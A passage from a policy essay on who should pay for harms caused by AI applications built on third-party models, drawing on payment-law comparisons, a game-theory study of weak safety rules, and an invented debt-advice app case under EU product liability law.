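| US product liability | No entry rule | Nobody named | Firms a court holds liable | Injured person proves defect and cause |
| EU product liability | No entry rule | Any liable firm, usually after a judgment | Depends on national law and the firms' contracts | Injured person, with presumptions in her favour |
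| EU unauthorised payments | Authorised firms | Bank, by the next business day | Firm whose part failed, otherwise mostly the bank | Each firm proves that its own part worked |
| British APP scams | Licensed payment firms | Victim's bank, normally within five business days | Half each | Bank proves the customer's gross negligence |
| Australian data sharing | Accredited firms, and others through a sponsor or principal | Nobody named | Firm that broke the rules | Bank shows it may have complied, then the user proves it did not |
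| Canadian data sharing (not yet in force) | Accredited firms | Nobody named | Firm that controlled the data | Probably the user, who must link her loss to a breach |
| US bank accounts | Firms with a contract | Bank | Depends on contracts | Bank proves that the user authorised the payment |

The difference between payments and data sharing probably comes from the kind of loss involved. A bank can refund a wrong payment overnight because the amount is known, but a leaked list of transactions has no set amount to refund, and the user may not know for months whether the leak has harmed her. Most harms from AI applications, apart from purchases by AI agents, are more like the leak, so next-day refunds would rarely suit them.

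### Harms without an amount or a clear victim

When a user disputes a payment, the bank can compare its amount and payee with the ones she agreed to. Returning the money then undoes most of the harm.

Suppose instead that a tenant-screening app built on another company's model wrongly reports to a landlord that an applicant has a conviction for fraud. She loses the flat, and perhaps the next two if other landlords use the same app. This is a libel. Her loss is hard to put a figure on, and the fee for the request doesn't indicate how large it could be. A correction sent to every landlord may be worth more to her than money.

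The victims of a biased decision may be impossible to identify. Suppose a hiring tool assesses two groups of 1,000 equally qualified people, and recommends 100 from the first group and 80 from the second. If bias explains the whole gap, 20 people in the second group missed a recommendation they should have had. But the tool rejected 920 people in that group, and no log shows which 20 they were. Paying all 920 the same amount would compensate 900 people who lost nothing.

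It is also hard to decide whether a model has failed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of older, single-purpose systems could test them against cases with known outcomes. The developer of a credit-scoring system, for example, can check its predictions of who will repay against past borrowers. A general-purpose model has no single task, so there is no equivalent set of right answers. Developers instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues judge the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

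This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a model provider to prove that its part worked. It is much less serious for a finished application. The question "When must I reply to this court claim?" has a right answer, and a builder can write 200 such questions and count the application's mistakes. The comparison with payments therefore works better for narrower applications.

Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend regulating the uses and effects of AI and considering everything that contributes to a risk, not just the model. That seems right for most harms, but it is less satisfactory when a faulty model update damages a thousand applications at once, because no single builder can repair the update.

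### Access, supervision and models anyone can download

Banks must serve authorised third-party providers, so they cannot respond to higher liability by refusing those firms access, whereas a model provider can close a builder's account. If a model provider makes a profit of €200 a year on a small builder and expects €300 a year in claims, it will raise the price, ask for insurance or stop supplying the builder. Any rule that puts more liability on model providers could therefore cause some builders to lose access, a risk that legislators did not face to the same degree in open banking.

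Supervisors also check that banks can pay what they owe. Model providers have less supervision, though the gap has narrowed in the EU, where providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and depends on a single definition. An update that cost 200 people €500 each would probably not count as a serious incident, so the AI Office might never hear of it.

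An AI model provider can cut off access to its models, but sometimes it can restrict some users only by cutting off everyone. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, describes one such case in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. In open banking, a bank can block one firm without disconnecting the others, because each firm identifies itself with a certificate.

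A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and published its full weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can now run the model without Moonshot's API, so Moonshot cannot check who these users are, see their requests or suspend them. Accreditation could still apply to the builder's product, or to a cloud company that runs the model for many builders, but Moonshot could not enforce it.

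Downloaded models make liability easier to divide in one way, because the builder keeps its own copy and nobody else can change it. If the builder installs a new version without testing it, the mistake is clearly its own. But if the builder runs out of money, there may be no larger firm to pay the claim.

### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

A rule for builders can also change what model providers do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study this reaction with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. Their paper, published in the journal PNAS, has two firms, which correspond to a model provider and an application builder. Events happen in a fixed order:

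1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one firm, both or neither.
2. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. The builder sees the result and decides how much to add.
4. Customers pay more for a safer and more capable product, and the two firms share the revenue.

Either firm can quit if it would otherwise lose money, in which case both earn nothing.

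The effect is easiest to see without performance, as in an earlier version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Let *p* be the safety of the provider's model and *s* the safety of the finished product, so that the builder adds *s* − *p*. If the firms share revenue equally, the simplest case is:

**provider's profit = s/2 − p²**

**builder's profit = s/2 − (s − p)²**

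Because cost rises with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a rule, the builder and the provider each add 0.25, because beyond that point the extra cost to each exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator requires the builder's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.40. The product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it less safe. The provider can now invest nothing, knowing that the builder must do all the work of reaching 0.40. The provider's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole investment, so its profit rises slightly.

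| Rule | Provider invests | Builder adds | Safety of the product | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.40 for the builder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.80 for the builder | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.40 for the provider | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Floors of 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the builder | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

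With these numbers, a floor for the builder lowers safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the floor keeps the product at least as safe as it was at the start. A floor of 0.80 for the builder alone improves safety, but it eliminates the builder's profit and nearly doubles the provider's.

The last row, an example from the earlier version, is better for everyone. The firms could not reach it by agreement, because the builder moves last. Once the provider had invested 0.50, the builder would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. The provider can foresee this, so it would not invest 0.50. A rule that binds both firms removes the problem.

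The PNAS paper proves that these results hold well beyond one set of numbers. Some floor for the builder will always lower safety if costs are squared, both firms would have invested in safety and performance without it, and work on either goal does not make the other much more expensive. Under similar conditions, setting floors for both firms slightly above what each would have chosen raises both safety and profits. A floor for the provider alone never lowers safety.

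Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 cases in which the firms could bargain over their shares of the revenue after learning of the rule. Weak floors still backfired, but only in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Rules that benefited both firms were more common.

### How well the assumptions fit AI applications

The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That may be true of a bank buying a fraud detector, but a person in debt cannot easily tell which advice app is safer. If safety brings in no revenue, neither firm invests in it without a rule. A weak rule for the builder then cannot reduce safety, because neither firm would have invested in it anyway.

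It also assumes that there is only one provider and one builder, that they know each other's costs, and that safety work by either firm adds to the same total. In practice, a builder may be unable to do the safety work that the provider leaves out. For example, a three-person firm can test answers about court deadlines but cannot retrain the model. Competition could help, since builders with a duty to meet would prefer a provider that had already done part of the work. Laufer and colleagues also suggest this. They present their results as possibilities in a theoretical model and do not measure the effects of any actual law.

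A loose historical parallel comes from the 1990s, when American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's libellous post because it moderated its forums. Its competitor CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which protects such services, partly because it feared they would stop moderating. The parallel is closer for American component suppliers, who can increase their legal risk by helping a customer with safety.

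Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, take the more traditional view that policy works best when it identifies the party best placed to prevent the harm. Laufer thinks looking for one such party misses the point, because both firms' contributions may be necessary. The disagreement narrows if one asks who is best placed to take each precaution. In a debt-advice app, the provider might be best placed to keep an old version of the model available, and the builder to test the new one. Laufer's warning still applies if the law then enforces only the builder's duty.

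The model does not settle whether to use liability or inspections, but its formulas suggest a reason not to rely on a fixed split of liability alone. If losses fall steadily as safety rises, and each firm must pay a fixed share of them, both firms would invest more. But a provider could still cut back when a floor forced the builder to do the work, because it would benefit from the builder's effort as much as from its own. Recourse that depends on what the provider did would work more like a floor for the provider.

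### A debt-advice app gives 200 people the wrong deadline

Suppose three people in an EU country run an app that advises 5,000 users on their debts, using a model they rent for €1,000 a month. The model provider updates the model without notice. Before the update, the app told anyone with a court claim to reply by the date on the form. Afterwards, it wrongly tells some users that complaining to the lender pauses the deadline, and 200 of them miss it and each pay €500 in extra costs.

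The total loss is €100,000. The builder can pay only €30,000, while the provider can pay any amount. The users can prove their losses, and the builder owes money to nobody else. These facts are invented, and the sums leave out legal costs.

| Scheme | Builder or its insurer pays | Provider pays | Users recover | Users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **API terms** | | | | |
| The provider's disclaimer holds | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
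| The builder recovers up to the cap | €30,000 | €12,000 | €42,000 | €58,000 |
| **Refund first, with recourse** | | | | |
| The provider repays everything promptly | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| The provider proves that its part worked | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| **Equal split** | | | | |
| The provider repays half of each refund | €30,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| The provider pays its half to users | €30,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
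| **Liability follows control** | | | | |
| The update alone was at fault | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Provider 60% at fault, builder 40% | €30,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 | €10,000 |
| **Compulsory insurance** | | | | |
| Cover of €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Cover of €3,265 | €33,265 | €0 | €33,265 | €66,735 |

Under typical API terms, users claim against the builder because their contract is with the builder. They share €30,000, or €150 each. If the builder can overcome the provider's disclaimer, it can recover at most a year's fees from the provider, which raises the average payment to €210 per user. The provider, which caused the change, therefore pays at most 12 per cent of the loss.

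Under a refund-first rule, the builder can use its €30,000 to refund 60 users in full the next day. If the provider must then repay the builder immediately, as in European payments law, the builder can reuse the money until all 200 users are refunded. But if the provider disputes the bill for a year, the other 140 must wait, and the builder may close before they get anything. A small first payer therefore needs quick recourse, or a rule that sends users to the provider when the builder cannot pay. If the provider shows that the model worked as documented, the builder bears the loss and runs out of money after the first 60 refunds.

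Under the equal split, how much users recover depends on whether the provider pays them directly. If the builder refunds users and then collects half from the provider, as a British victim's bank does from the other firm, the builder's €30,000 runs out once refunds reach €60,000. If the provider paid its €50,000 directly to users, they would recover €80,000, including the builder's €30,000. The order of payment matters much less in Britain because banks there can usually afford to pay first.

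If liability follows control, the result depends on evidence about the update. Suppose both versions are tested on 100 of the users' questions, and the old version gives one wrong deadline while the new one gives 30. The provider controlled the update, so it should pay the whole €100,000. It might reply that the builder could have chosen a version of the model that would not change, and tested the new one before switching. If a court accepted part of this argument and put 40 per cent of the fault on the builder, the builder would owe €40,000 but be unable to pay €10,000 of it. Joint and several liability would let the users collect that €10,000 from the provider.

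Compulsory insurance would repay everyone in full if the builder had €100,000 of cover with no exclusion for AI. But the European formula for firms that read accounts would require only €3,265 of cover, the same as for the toymaker with 5,000 users, which would add about €16 to each user's €150. Insurance also makes builders bear a cost that should fall on the provider. Because the €12,000 cap also limits what the builder's insurer can recover from the provider, builders would pay, through their premiums, at least €88,000 of a loss caused by the provider's update.

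If the builder had €100,000 of its own, the users would recover everything under all five schemes. The choice between schemes would then affect only the two firms and their incentives. Users lose most of the money in the table because the builder can't pay, and a fairer division of fault does not fix that unless it brings in someone else who can.

### Why the Product Liability Directive does not cover these losses

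None of the 200 users could claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), even from a provider that could afford it. The users have lost only money, and the directive's introduction says that such losses should not trigger liability "by themselves".

Those two words leave some room for financial claims. A person who suffers an injury or other damage covered by the directive can recover all the resulting material losses, including lost income. Suppose a faulty AI-controlled heater burns a user, and she misses a court deadline because she is in hospital. She could include the resulting €500 in extra costs in her claim. The app's users paid the same €500 for the same missed deadline, but they had not been injured first.

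The users, like the traveller misled by the travel agency's chatbot, can still sue the builder under their contract or, in some countries, try to prove that the provider was careless. For most of them, €500 would not justify the cost of a case against a large foreign company. A group action could spread that cost, but it would not remove the legal obstacle.

### The same update causes an injury

Suppose the update has a second effect. A user with diabetes asks the app how to cut her spending, and it tells her she can safely take her insulin every other day. She follows the advice and spends weeks in hospital. Her medical costs and lost income come to €70,000, and national law allows her €30,000 for pain and suffering, so the total is again €100,000.

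Under the directive, she can now claim the full amount from the builder, or from the provider if the model was defective.

| | 200 users lose €500 each | One user suffers a €100,000 injury |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | No | Yes, if the product is recent enough |
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Usually, to recover from the provider | No |
| Does she get help with evidence? | Depends on national law | Yes, through disclosure and presumptions |
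| Users recover if the model was defective | €30,000 to €42,000 under API terms | €100,000 |
| Users recover if only the builder is liable | €30,000 | €30,000 |

If the builder pays its €30,000, the provider must pay the other €70,000. The builder then has no money left, so its promise to indemnify the provider is worth nothing. The provider's best option is to avoid liability altogether by showing that the model was not defective.

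It could also argue that the app supplied information rather than a product. This argument is stronger here than it was for the talking bear, because the app's whole purpose is to give advice, as was the newspaper column's in the horseradish case. A court's ruling on this could determine whether she recovers €100,000 or much less.

Which rules apply also depends on when each product was released or updated. If the provider released the model in June 2026, before the new rules' start date of 9 December, and updated it in March 2027, the new rules would cover the model only if the update was a substantial modification. An update could qualify if it increases the risk and changes the model's purpose or performance in a way the provider had not foreseen. A small adjustment would not qualify, so the claim against the provider would fall under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.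 The new rules could still cover the builder's app if it was launched in 2027.

A second injured user might have an easier case. The European Union's directive allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Legislators probably had physical goods in mind, but copies of one model version are more alike than physical goods from the same series. If courts treat a model version as a production series, the first user's expert evidence could help everyone the update harmed.

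The builder or the provider may argue that she should have asked her doctor. A court can reduce her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the injury, though trusting a confident answer from an app she used for advice may not have been careless. The firms cannot reduce what they owe her by blaming somebody else, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the app.

She has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so much of the evidence could be gone before she sues.
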